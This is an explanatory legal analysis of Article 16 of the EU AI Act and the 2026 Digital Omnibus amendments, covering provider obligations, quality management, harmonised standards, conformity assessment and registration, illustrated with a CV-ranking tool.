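# Article 16 of the EU AI Act: the obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems

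## What Article 16 requires, of whom and from when

Article 16 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists the obligations of "providers", the companies and public bodies that bring high-risk AI systems onto the European market. Most of its twelve points, (a) to (l), are short because longer articles elsewhere in the Act hold the detail. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending act better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application of Article 16 and rewrote several of the provisions it relies on, but did not change the wording of Article 16 itself.

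In plain words, the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* comes to this:

| The provider must | Details in | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (a) make sure the system meets the Section 2 requirements, which run from risk management to cybersecurity | Articles 8 to 15 | the system |
| (b) put its name or trade mark and a contact address on the system or, failing that, on the packaging or documents | no other article | the system |
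| (c) have a quality management system, meaning documented policies and procedures for securing compliance | Article 17 | the company |
| (d) keep the documentation | Article 18 | the company |
| (e) keep the logs that the system generates automatically, where it controls them | Article 19 | the company |
| (f) put the system through a conformity assessment before release | Article 43 | the system |
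| (g) draw up an EU declaration of conformity | Article 47 | the system |
| (h) affix the CE marking | Article 48 | the system |
| (i) register in the EU database | Article 49(1) | the authorities |
| (j) take corrective action where needed and give information about it | Article 20 | the system and the authorities |
| (k) show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the system conforms | Article 21, which point (k) does not cite | the authorities |
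| (l) meet the EU's accessibility rules | Directives (EU) 2016/2102 and 2019/882 | the system |

Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III sets requirements for the system, such as Article 10's quality criteria for training data. Section 3, which includes Article 16, sets obligations for people and organisations. Article 16(a) connects the two by making one identifiable provider responsible for ensuring that the system meets the Section 2 requirements. A provider can therefore breach Article 16 by having no quality management system, even if its product meets all of those requirements. The person responsible for meeting the requirements can also change while the requirements stay the same.

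### The product-safety model

The list in Article 16 follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which has governed toys, lifts and medical devices for decades. The maker checks the product against the legal requirements, in many cases without an outside inspector, then declares in writing that it conforms and affixes the CE marking. Afterwards, the maker keeps records, corrects faults and explains itself to any authority that asks. Points (a) and (f) cover the check, (g) the declaration and (h) the marking, while (d), (j) and (k) apply mostly after release.

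Articles 23 and 24 require importers and distributors to check that the provider has met certain obligations. The current text of both articles appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An importer must verify that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the technical documentation, and that the system bears its CE marking. A distributor must check for the marking, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, and must verify that the provider has complied with points (b) and (c) of Article 16.

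Legal requirements such as an "appropriate level of accuracy" are too general for an engineer to test software against. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards made at the Commission's request, supply the technical detail. Once the Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, one standard, on quality management systems, had come out that month, and the others were still under development.

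The regulatory model was made for products that are finished when they leave the factory. Software often changes after its release, sometimes because the customer modifies it, and these changes cause most of the hard cases.

### Who the provider is

Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and uses its own name or trademark when placing it on the market or putting it into service. It does not matter whether customers pay for the system. "Placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU as part of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supply for first use directly to the user, or for the provider's own use. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for private, non-professional purposes.

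Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that falls under the EU legislation listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. In the second, the system's intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission issued draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

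Suppose a company of 60 people sells employers software that ranks job applicants by how well their applications fit a job description. The software is almost certainly high-risk, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as its example of a high-risk use in employment. Article 6(3) allows a provider to assess an Annex III system as not high-risk, for example where it performs only a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Scoring someone's CV for a job is almost certainly profiling.

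The company is the provider and the employers are deployers. The company remains the provider even if a contractor wrote the code or the software is given away. If it also uses the tool to rank its own applicants, it is both provider and deployer. The Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, so it would still cover the company if it were based outside the EU. The company would then have to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before selling there.

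### When someone else becomes the provider

Article 25(1) transfers the duties of Article 16 to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party in three situations, and a version of each can arise with the CV-ranking tool.

Suppose a large employer sells the tool to its franchisees under its own brand. Under point (a), the employer becomes the provider, even though it has not changed the code. Point (a) allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, so the two firms could agree that the software company will continue to do the compliance work, but it is unclear how far an authority must respect such a contract. The wording covers anyone who puts their name or trademark on the system, even without selling it, so an employer that wants its own logo on the ranking screen has reason to read the clause before signing.

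Point (b) concerns a customer who makes a substantial modification to a system that stays high-risk. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with Section 2 or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The idea comes from product-safety law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, reduces the Commission's guide to that law to a rule of thumb that a change after release is substantial if the maker's first risk assessment did not cover it, it creates a new danger or worsens an existing one, and the product then needs further safeguards.

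Schnurr's main example resembles that of the CV-ranking company. A retailer buys a screening tool whose provider assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, and it is hard to disagree under the definition, because the purpose, the data and the functions have all changed.

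Schnurr then considers smaller changes to the example, where the answers are less certain. The retailer might keep the tool as it is but use it for every vacancy, from cashier to finance director. Schnurr leaves this case open, but the Act's definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", which suggests that an assessment for shop jobs does not cover hiring directors. HR might also retrain the model each year on the latest applications, slightly changing how it treats different groups. Or it might change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor supplies. The vendor could hardly claim that it didn't foresee customers using that page, but it may have assessed only the default settings.

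Whether a later change counts as substantial therefore depends largely on how much the first provider's assessment covered. Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that keep learning after release, where changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. A broader assessment costs the CV-ranking company more at the start, but it lets customers make more changes without accidentally becoming providers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows that the Commission must issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification, which Schnurr still described as forthcoming in June 2026.

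Point (c) covers systems that become high-risk because their purpose changes. For example, a firm licenses a general chatbot, connects to it by software and writes a prompt template to build a tool that takes in a job description with a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The change of purpose alone makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system, even though the chatbot is technically unchanged.

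The case is harder when there is no separate tool, and HR staff use the same chatbot as a general assistant to summarise CVs or draw up comparisons while ranking candidates by hand. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is enough to make the deployer a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. CERRE's project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold, but the Act's text gives the warning some backing. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions and sales material, and a few employees' habits do not change those. Under point (c), however, a deployer can plainly modify that purpose, so a management instruction to shortlist with the chatbot would probably count as a modification. Point (c) offers no good answer for an AI agent that starts screening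 applicants during a broader task without anyone having decided that it should.

### What the first provider still owes

Once any of these situations arises, the first provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". The CV-ranking company keeps its duties for the copies that other customers use. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider under Article 25(2) by providing the necessary information, the technical access that can reasonably be expected and other assistance. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. They also added breaches of this duty to the infringements that can lead to a fine. Trade secrets remain protected under Article 25(5).

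The first provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exemption helps the maker of the chatbot, but it does not seem to help the CV-ranking company, whose product is already high-risk. Even the chatbot maker may still have duties under Article 25(4), which requires anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to settle information and access in a written agreement with that system's provider. Free and open-source components are excepted, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2), and Schnurr notes that it is not yet clear which paragraph prevails when a firm builds a system restricted in this way into a high-risk one. He also finds no direct duty on the modifier to notify the original provider, so the CV-ranking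 company could cease to be the provider of a customer's copy without knowing it.

Article 25(3) covers AI inside physical products. If a lift manufacturer buys an AI safety component and sells it with the lift under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider and must comply with Article 16. The same is true if the component is put into service under the manufacturer's name after the lift is on the market. This rule applies only to products in Section A of Annex I. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B. Article 16 does not apply to products in that section, and the Commission is to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules.

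### When the duties apply

Article 16 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The CV-ranking company's system is in the first group.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems released before the application date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. According to Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, a provider that lawfully supplied one unit before the date may keep supplying units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design remains unchanged. This works well for a physical device but is much less clear for a subscription service, because the Act defines substantial modification but not a significant change in design, and the recital uses both "unchanged" and "significant change". If the CV-ranking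 company wants to rely on the rule, it should be able to prove which version it was selling on 1 December 2027 and limit later changes to its design.

For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, by which date their providers and deployers must comply "in any case". This deadline appears in the paragraph on systems already released, and the 2024 text had the same date. The wording therefore does not support the reading in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, which presents the deadline as a deferral from 2026 to 2030 for public-sector systems generally. For example, a ranking tool already on the market in 2026 has until August 2030, but one that a city council first buys in 2028, as a new product, has to comply at once.

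The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Conformity assessment (Article 43) and the declaration of conformity, CE marking and registration (Articles 47 to 49) are in Section 5, which falls under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. Read literally, these articles already apply, and some of them address the provider directly, independently of Article 16. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, warns in general terms against assuming a blanket extension.

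Before Article 16 applies, though, these provisions have almost no effect on a provider. They all concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A conformity assessment by definition demonstrates that a system meets the Section 2 requirements, which are also postponed, so a provider has nothing yet to demonstrate, declare or mark. The early start seems to be a drafting accident. The 2024 text postponed Article 6(1) and "the corresponding obligations", wherever they appeared in the Act, while the new version postpones whole Sections. The early start is also useful, because Section 5 includes the rules on harmonised standards, which providers need before their own duties begin.

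Article 111(2) sets the cut-off for the grace period at "the date of application of Chapter III", but the chapter has more than one such date. The better reading is that the cut-off is the compliance date that applies to the system in question, which for the CV-ranking company is 2 December 2027. Recital 39 supports this reading by referring to systems released before "the relevant provisions" apply, and Cooley reads the cut-off the same way. Someone could still argue for 2 August 2026, which would leave a tool released in March 2027 with no grace period.

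## Duties concerning the system and the company's organisation

Under Article 8, whether a system meets the Section 2 requirements, as point (a) of Article 16 demands, depends on its intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The bar therefore rises as techniques improve, and a ranking method that is good enough for shop jobs may be inadequate for hiring surgeons. For the CV-ranking company, the other seven articles come to this:

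| Article | What it demands | Evidence for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse; reduce them; repeat this throughout the system's life | A dated list of risks, such as low rankings for people with career breaks, with the countermeasure and the remaining risk for each |
| 10, data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; look for biases | A record of where the CVs came from, who labelled them, and which occupations, countries and groups have too few |
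| 11, technical documentation | Draw up a file before release that shows compliance, and keep it up to date | The file itself, covering the design, the data and the signed test reports |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | A log entry for each ranking, with the time, the model version, the scores and any manual change |
| 13, transparency | Give deployers output that they can interpret, with instructions for use | A manual that explains the score, declares the accuracy and names the jobs for which the tool works less well |
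| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | A screen on which recruiters can open and move up low-ranked applications, and a trial showing that they do |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it throughout the system's life | Test results, including for CVs with unusual layouts and CVs with hidden text meant to raise the score |

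Some of this evidence is hard to produce. A test for ethnic bias needs data on applicants' ethnic origin, which CVs rarely include and data protection law restricts. The Act lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. The company may find it easier to start with invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

### How accurate is accurate enough

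Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify a number. It requires the provider to declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand.

The choice of metric matters because a tool can score well on one and badly on another. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 20 of them are suitable, and the tool's cut-off score lets 10 through, 9 of whom are suitable. The tool has sorted 188 of the 200 correctly, so its accuracy in the everyday sense is 94%, though a tool that rejected everyone would score 90%. Precision, the share of those let through who are suitable, is also 90%. But recall, the share of suitable people whom the tool lets through, is only 45%, because it turned away 11 of the 20. The employer, who pays for the tool, will notice poor precision quickly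 but may never notice poor recall, which harms the rejected applicants the Act is there to protect.

An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. If the 20 suitable applicants are ten women and ten men, and three of the women and six of the men get through, recall is 30% for women and 60% for men. But 20 people are too few for firm conclusions. Even for the whole group, a 95% confidence interval around the 45% runs from about 26% to 66%. The company would need test data from many vacancies to declare a figure with any confidence, and even more to compare groups.

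All of these figures depend on who decided that an applicant was "suitable". If the company uses recruiters' past decisions, the tool scores well by repeating their prejudices. Later job performance sounds more objective, but employers observe it only for the people they hired. A panel of experts could rate a sample of CVs afresh, but this is slower and covers fewer cases. The test data must also match the intended purpose, because results from applications for shop jobs in Germany are weak evidence of how the tool performs on applications from engineers in Portugal.

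The last choice is the threshold, for which the company at least has benchmarks. If two experienced recruiters agree on only 70% of CVs, it makes little sense to require the tool to agree with either of them on 95%. Comparable tools are another benchmark. Article 8 refers to the state of the art, so a provider well behind its competitors would need to explain why.

The company has less freedom than the word "appropriate" suggests. Annex IV, which sets out the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. If the company reported only the 94%, it would struggle to defend that choice to an authority, because its own risk analysis should have identified rejecting suitable applicants as a main harm. However, an authority would find it much harder to show that 80% recall is adequate and 75% is not.

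A European standard on accuracy is in the early stages of preparation. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Such a standard could help the company choose and report a metric, but it is unlikely to set the score a CV-ranking tool must reach.

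### The quality management system

Point (c) requires a quality management system, and Article 17(1) lists 13 elements, (a) to (m), that the company's written policies, procedures and instructions must cover. A software company of 60 people probably does much of the engineering part already, even if informally, but the regulatory procedures are more likely to be new to it.

Element (a) requires a compliance strategy that covers conformity assessment and the handling of modifications. Element (e) requires the company to state which technical standards it applies and how it meets requirements that no harmonised standard covers. In practice, this could be a short document plus a checklist for each release. One question on the checklist would be whether the change is a substantial modification.

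The engineering elements are design control (b), quality control during development (c), testing before, during and after development (d), data management (f) and the risk management system of Article 9 (g). Code review and automated tests count towards these elements if the company writes down its rules and follows them. Data management is often the weakest element. The company should be able to trace every batch of training CVs to its source and say who labelled it, when to delete it and whether the customer's contract allowed its use for training.

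After release, the company needs procedures for monitoring the system (h), reporting serious incidents (i) and communicating with authorities, customers and others (j). If a customer tells a support employee that older applicants always seem to end up at the bottom, the employee must know that this is more than an ordinary complaint, and whom to tell.

The remaining elements are record-keeping (k), resources, including security of supply (l), and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff (m). Security of supply matters if the tool relies on another firm's language model, because the supplier may withdraw the version in use and the company would then need a tested replacement. In a small firm, the head of engineering may be responsible for both setting the release date and approving the test report. Article 17 does not expressly forbid this, but it is a poor arrangement,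 and the company could give a second manager the power to block a release.

Article 17(2) lets providers scale the quality management system to their size, but they must keep the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. Banks and other financial institutions can satisfy most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them under financial services law, except for the requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

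An existing quality certificate is a useful start but does not cover everything Article 17 requires. In slides for a July 2026 webinar, the British standards body BSI (2026) compared the article with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It found that neither covers serious incident reporting, communication with authorities or a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for data management, but an organisation can choose which controls to adopt. BSI sells standards and certification, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but these gaps exist because neither standard was written to implement the AI Act.

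### EN 18286 and the standards still missing

EN 18286:2026 is the standard written for this purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. It sets requirements and guidance for establishing and maintaining a quality management system at organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's recognised standards organisations, adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Some sources therefore date the standard to July and others, such as European Parliament Research, to October.

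On a literal reading, this citation of EN 18286 creates no presumption of conformity with Article 17, the article the standard supports. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1), in the 2024 text, limits the presumption to "the requirements set out in Section 2", and Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission described the presumption in the same way in its request for the standards, naming Articles 9 to 15. An implementing decision that cites a standard cannot widen Article 40.

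There is a case for a more generous reading, because the Commission asked for a standard on quality management and then cited it, which would have little point if the citation had no legal effect. An authority would also find it awkward to fault a company for following the standard properly. Still, CEN-CENELEC promises companies only "a clearer route" to demonstrating conformity, which is a fair description. The company should treat EN 18286 as strong evidence of compliance with Article 17 and keep a table matching each element of Article 17(1) to its own procedures.

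On either reading, following a quality management standard does not establish that the tool itself is accurate, secure or trained on representative data. Those requirements need separate standards, which are late. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. Catalogue entries such as DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg, show what stage each standard has reached. "Enquiry" is the stage at which national standards bodies and the public comment on a draft.

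| Subject | Draft | Last recorded stage | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | German enquiry ended 11 November 2026 | DIN |
| Quality of datasets (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | Under development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | Project with no draft listed | DIN |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
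| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft dated January 2027 | DIN |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry ended 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed | DIN |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |

The enquiry on EN 18286 was still a few weeks away in late October 2025, and the standard was cited in October 2026, so the last stages took just under a year. At that speed, the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity could be ready before the CV-ranking company's duties begin on 2 December 2027. The timing for the transparency standard would be very tight. The standards on accuracy and bias, which matter most for this product, will probably come too late. The duties apply even if the standards are not ready,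 so the company should plan to justify its own methods on those points.

CEN and CENELEC have already shortened the process of developing standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a draft that does well at the enquiry can skip the formal vote. The drafting committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so a provider may build its procedures on a text that the committee is already revising. The process has also drawn criticism for a lack of openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

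### Keeping documents and logs

Under point (d), the provider must keep the documents listed in Article 18 available to the authorities for ten years after the system is placed on the market or put into service. These are the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation, the EU declaration of conformity and, where a notified body was involved, its decisions and the changes it approved. Article 18 does not require the company to keep the training CVs themselves for ten years, and data protection law would usually prevent it from doing so.

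The ten-year period is harder to apply to software than to a lift. If the company sells one version of its tool from December 2027 to June 2030, the period ends in December 2037 when counted from the first sale, or June 2040 when counted from the last. EU product law generally applies to each individual product, which favours the later date for installed copies, but a hosted service has no separate copies. Storage costs little, so the company would do well to count from the day it last supplied the version.

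Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a recruitment system, since a rejected applicant might be able to bring a discrimination claim later than that, depending on the country. Article 26(6) places a parallel duty on deployers for the logs under their control.

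If the company runs the tool as a hosted service, the logs are on servers it operates, so in practice it controls them. But the company usually handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf, and the employer may order it to delete everything when the contract ends. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes an exception where EU law requires storage, and Article 19 appears to be such a law. Yet Article 19 itself gives way to data protection law, so each rule depends on the other. A sensible contract would require the company to keep the logs for six months after each ranking, with as little personal data in them as their purpose allows.

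When the software is installed on the employer's own servers, the employer normally controls the logs and must keep them. The company still has to build the logging function under Article 12 and, where relevant, explain in the instructions how to collect and store the logs. A default setting that overwrites them after 30 days would cause customers to breach their duty to keep them. In other arrangements, control is a matter of degree. If the software sends copies of its logs back to the company, the company controls those copies. If the company's technicians can only view the logs during a support call, the company probably does not control them, because the technicians cannot decide how long the logs are kept.

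### Accessibility

Point (l) requires the provider to ensure that the system complies with accessibility requirements "in accordance with" two directives. Directive (EU) 2016/2102 requires public sector bodies to make their websites and mobile apps usable by people with disabilities, for instance with a screen reader. Directive (EU) 2019/882, the European Accessibility Act, covers a list of products and consumer services such as smartphones, cash machines, online shops and consumer banking. Recruitment software that a private employer buys for its HR department falls under neither directive. Does point (l) nevertheless require the CV-ranking company to make its software accessible?

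The wording of point (l) gives some support for extending the accessibility duty beyond what Directives (EU) 2016/2102 and (EU) 2019/882 already require. It refers to "the high-risk AI system" without qualification, whereas point (e) covers logs only when they are under the provider's control. Recital 80 also supports this reading, because it cites the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities and calls for full and equal access for everyone who uses AI or may be affected by it. The recital refers to accessibility requirements "including" the two directives, which suggests that the duty does not end with them. Point (l) would also seem to have no purpose if it merely repeated existing law.

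Against this, a system can hardly comply "in accordance with" a directive that does not apply to it. Point (l) does not specify whether the directives' own limits, such as the exception for disproportionate burdens, would carry over. Nor does it specify which of the European Accessibility Act's separate requirements for products and services would govern business software. A legislature that wanted to extend consumer rules to every high-risk system would probably have settled these questions. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot itself create a duty.

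The narrower reading is better, and point (l) still has an effect under it. If a city council uses the tool on its recruitment website, the council has the accessibility duty under the 2016 directive. Point (l) makes the provider responsible as well, so the council can expect a product that meets the requirements from the start. The provider cannot easily maintain separate versions for public and other customers, so it has good reason to make the whole product accessible whichever reading prevails. Under Recital 80, providers should do this by design, and blind recruiters at private firms need an accessible product as much as those at public bodies.

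## Duties before release, after release and towards the authorities

Before the CV-ranking company sells its first licence, it has to assess the tool, sign a declaration, add the CE marking and its own name, and register. It carries out the assessment itself, because Article 43(2), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, prescribes "internal control" for every use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring.

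Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the Section 2 requirements. It also checks that the design process and the plans for monitoring the tool after release match the documentation. No outsider has to see the result before release, and Annex VI does not require the person who checks the tool to be independent of the people who built it. The company would still be wise to choose someone independent and to keep a signed record of what that person examined. Article 43(6) lets the Commission replace self-assessment with assessment by a notified body for any of these uses.

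### When an outside body has to check

Point 1 of Annex III covers biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, to show that they meet the Section 2 requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. The only standard cited so far concerns quality management, so in practice these providers need a notified body for now.

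Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can require more tests or run its own, and as a last resort it can inspect the trained model. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years and audits the provider periodically. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on the market) acts as the notified body.

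AI in the products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product, with the Section 2 requirements added. The 2024 text of Article 43(3) also carried over the parts of Annex VII on technical documentation, but left out those on quality management. A medical-device maker therefore needed a quality management system under Article 16(c) that the AI Act's own assessment did not cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to add quality management to the assessment. Recital 18 calls this a "technical correction" to align the procedure with Article 16, but the change gives assessors more to examine. The recital softens this by confirming that manufacturers can build the Article 17 elements into the quality system they already run under product law.

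The AI Act does not require a notified body for every Annex I product containing high-risk AI, although many people believe it does. The belief comes from Article 6(1), which makes such a system high-risk only if the product itself must undergo third-party assessment. But some product laws, such as EU toy law, let a manufacturer avoid the third party by applying harmonised standards. Recital 20 of the 2026 amendment explains that the AI Act does not take this option away, and the amended Article 43(3) now confirms it, provided the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. Until those exist, a toy maker cannot use the option for a toy with high-risk AI, so the belief is roughly right in practice for now.

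The two changes to Article 43(3) are also hard to reconcile. The paragraph now applies the points of Annex VII under which a notified body approves and audits the quality management system, yet it allows some manufacturers to do without a notified body. The sensible reading is that these manufacturers assess their own quality management system, because otherwise the option would have little value.

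In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu object to the Act's reliance on product law. They argue that it produces a risk classification that neglects AI-specific risks, and they question whether several of the procedures are suitable for assessing AI. They have a point, since legislators decided which products need outside assessment largely with other dangers in mind. The 2026 amendment keeps this reliance but removes one odd result, so that a product that needs third-party assessment only because of, say, radio interference no longer makes its AI high-risk.

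### How many notified bodies there are

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act is uncertain, and probably small. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for biometric AI and described itself as the first. But accreditation only confirms competence. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains on its *Notification* page that a body may assess systems under the Act only after a national authority has verified and designated it and notified the Commission and the other member states. The codes that authorities must use to specify what each body may assess became law only in July 2026. Providers can check NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, before planning a release date.

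Medical devices face the same problem. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could hinder the Act. The 2026 amendment allows bodies already notified under product law to assess AI in the products that law covers, if their original notification checked certain requirements, such as independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

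Recital 18 describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would end six months before the Annex I duties begin, which would defeat much of its purpose. But Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying, so a body that applies in time can argue that it may continue while the authority decides.

### Declaration, marking and registration

Once the tool has passed its conformity assessment, the company draws up the EU declaration of conformity. Under Annex V, the declaration must identify the tool and the company, state that the tool complies with the Act and that the company alone is responsible for the declaration, and list the standards used. It must also be dated and signed, with the signatory's name and function. If a notified body took part, the declaration must name the body and identify the certificate it issued. The company must translate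 the declaration for the authorities of each country where it sells the tool. By drawing up the declaration, the company assumes responsibility for the tool's compliance with Section 2.

Because the tool processes personal data, Annex V requires the declaration to state that the tool complies with the GDPR. This statement deserves a lawyer's attention because much of that compliance depends on the employer, who decides why to collect applications and how long to keep them. The company can honestly vouch for its own training data and for a design that permits lawful use, and it should record that it signed on that basis.

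A tool delivered over the internet has no casing for a CE marking, so Article 48 provides for a digital one, which users must be able to reach easily through the interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. The login screen or an "About" page would be enough, and the company can also put its name and contact address there, as point (b) requires. If another firm's recruitment platform calls the tool in the background, recruiters may never see the company's own screens, so the marking and the address can go in the accompanying documentation. A notified body's number follows the marking only if that body was responsible for the assessment, so a plain "CE" on the CV-ranking tool means that the company carried out the assessment itself.

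The company then registers itself and the tool in the EU database under Article 49(1). The entry covers the tool's intended purpose, the data it uses, its basic logic and the countries where it is available, and includes copies of the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The entry is public, so rejected applicants, journalists and competitors can read the accuracy figure that the instructions must include. The technical documentation and test reports stay private. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section with fewer details.

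Article 49(1) covers only Annex III systems, so AI in a lift or a toy does not have to be registered in the database unless it also falls under Annex III. It also excludes critical infrastructure systems, such as AI that helps control an electricity grid, which providers register at national level. A city council that uses the CV-ranking tool must also register, because public authorities must record their own use of Annex III systems in the database.

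Article 49(2) separately requires providers to register an Annex III system that they have judged not to be high-risk. The Commission proposed to abolish this registration. Parliament and the Council kept it, but the 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries from the form. The public can still see who claims an exemption and on which legal ground, while an authority that doubts the claim must ask for the full assessment. The CV-ranking company cannot claim this exemption, because its tool profiles people. If it registered the tool as exempt anyway to avoid the Section 2 requirements, it could be fined under Article 80.

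### When a change needs a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current customer will use the changed version. The CV-ranking company would have to repeat the internal control and update the documentation, the declaration and the database entry. A biometric provider has less freedom to decide that a change is minor, because it must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough.

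Suppose the tool learns from recruiters' choices and retrains itself every week. Running a new assessment each time would be unworkable, so the company has to rely on the exemption for changes it determined in advance. Annex IV requires the documentation to include a detailed description of the changes to the system and its performance, the technical means of keeping it compliant, and the test reports. A sentence saying that the model improves with use would not be enough.

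A usable plan would set limits. For example, the company might release an update only if the tool still lets through more than 78% of suitable applicants, with a gap of no more than five percentage points between women and men. An update that reached 80% overall but had a nine-point gap would fail, and the tool would keep the previous version. The company should compare each update with the version it originally assessed, because 30 weekly losses of half a point would each look harmless but add up to 15 points. It also needs to test on CVs that recruiters have judged without seeing the ranking. Otherwise the tool would learn from choices it had already influenced, a feedback loop that Article 15 requires providers to control.

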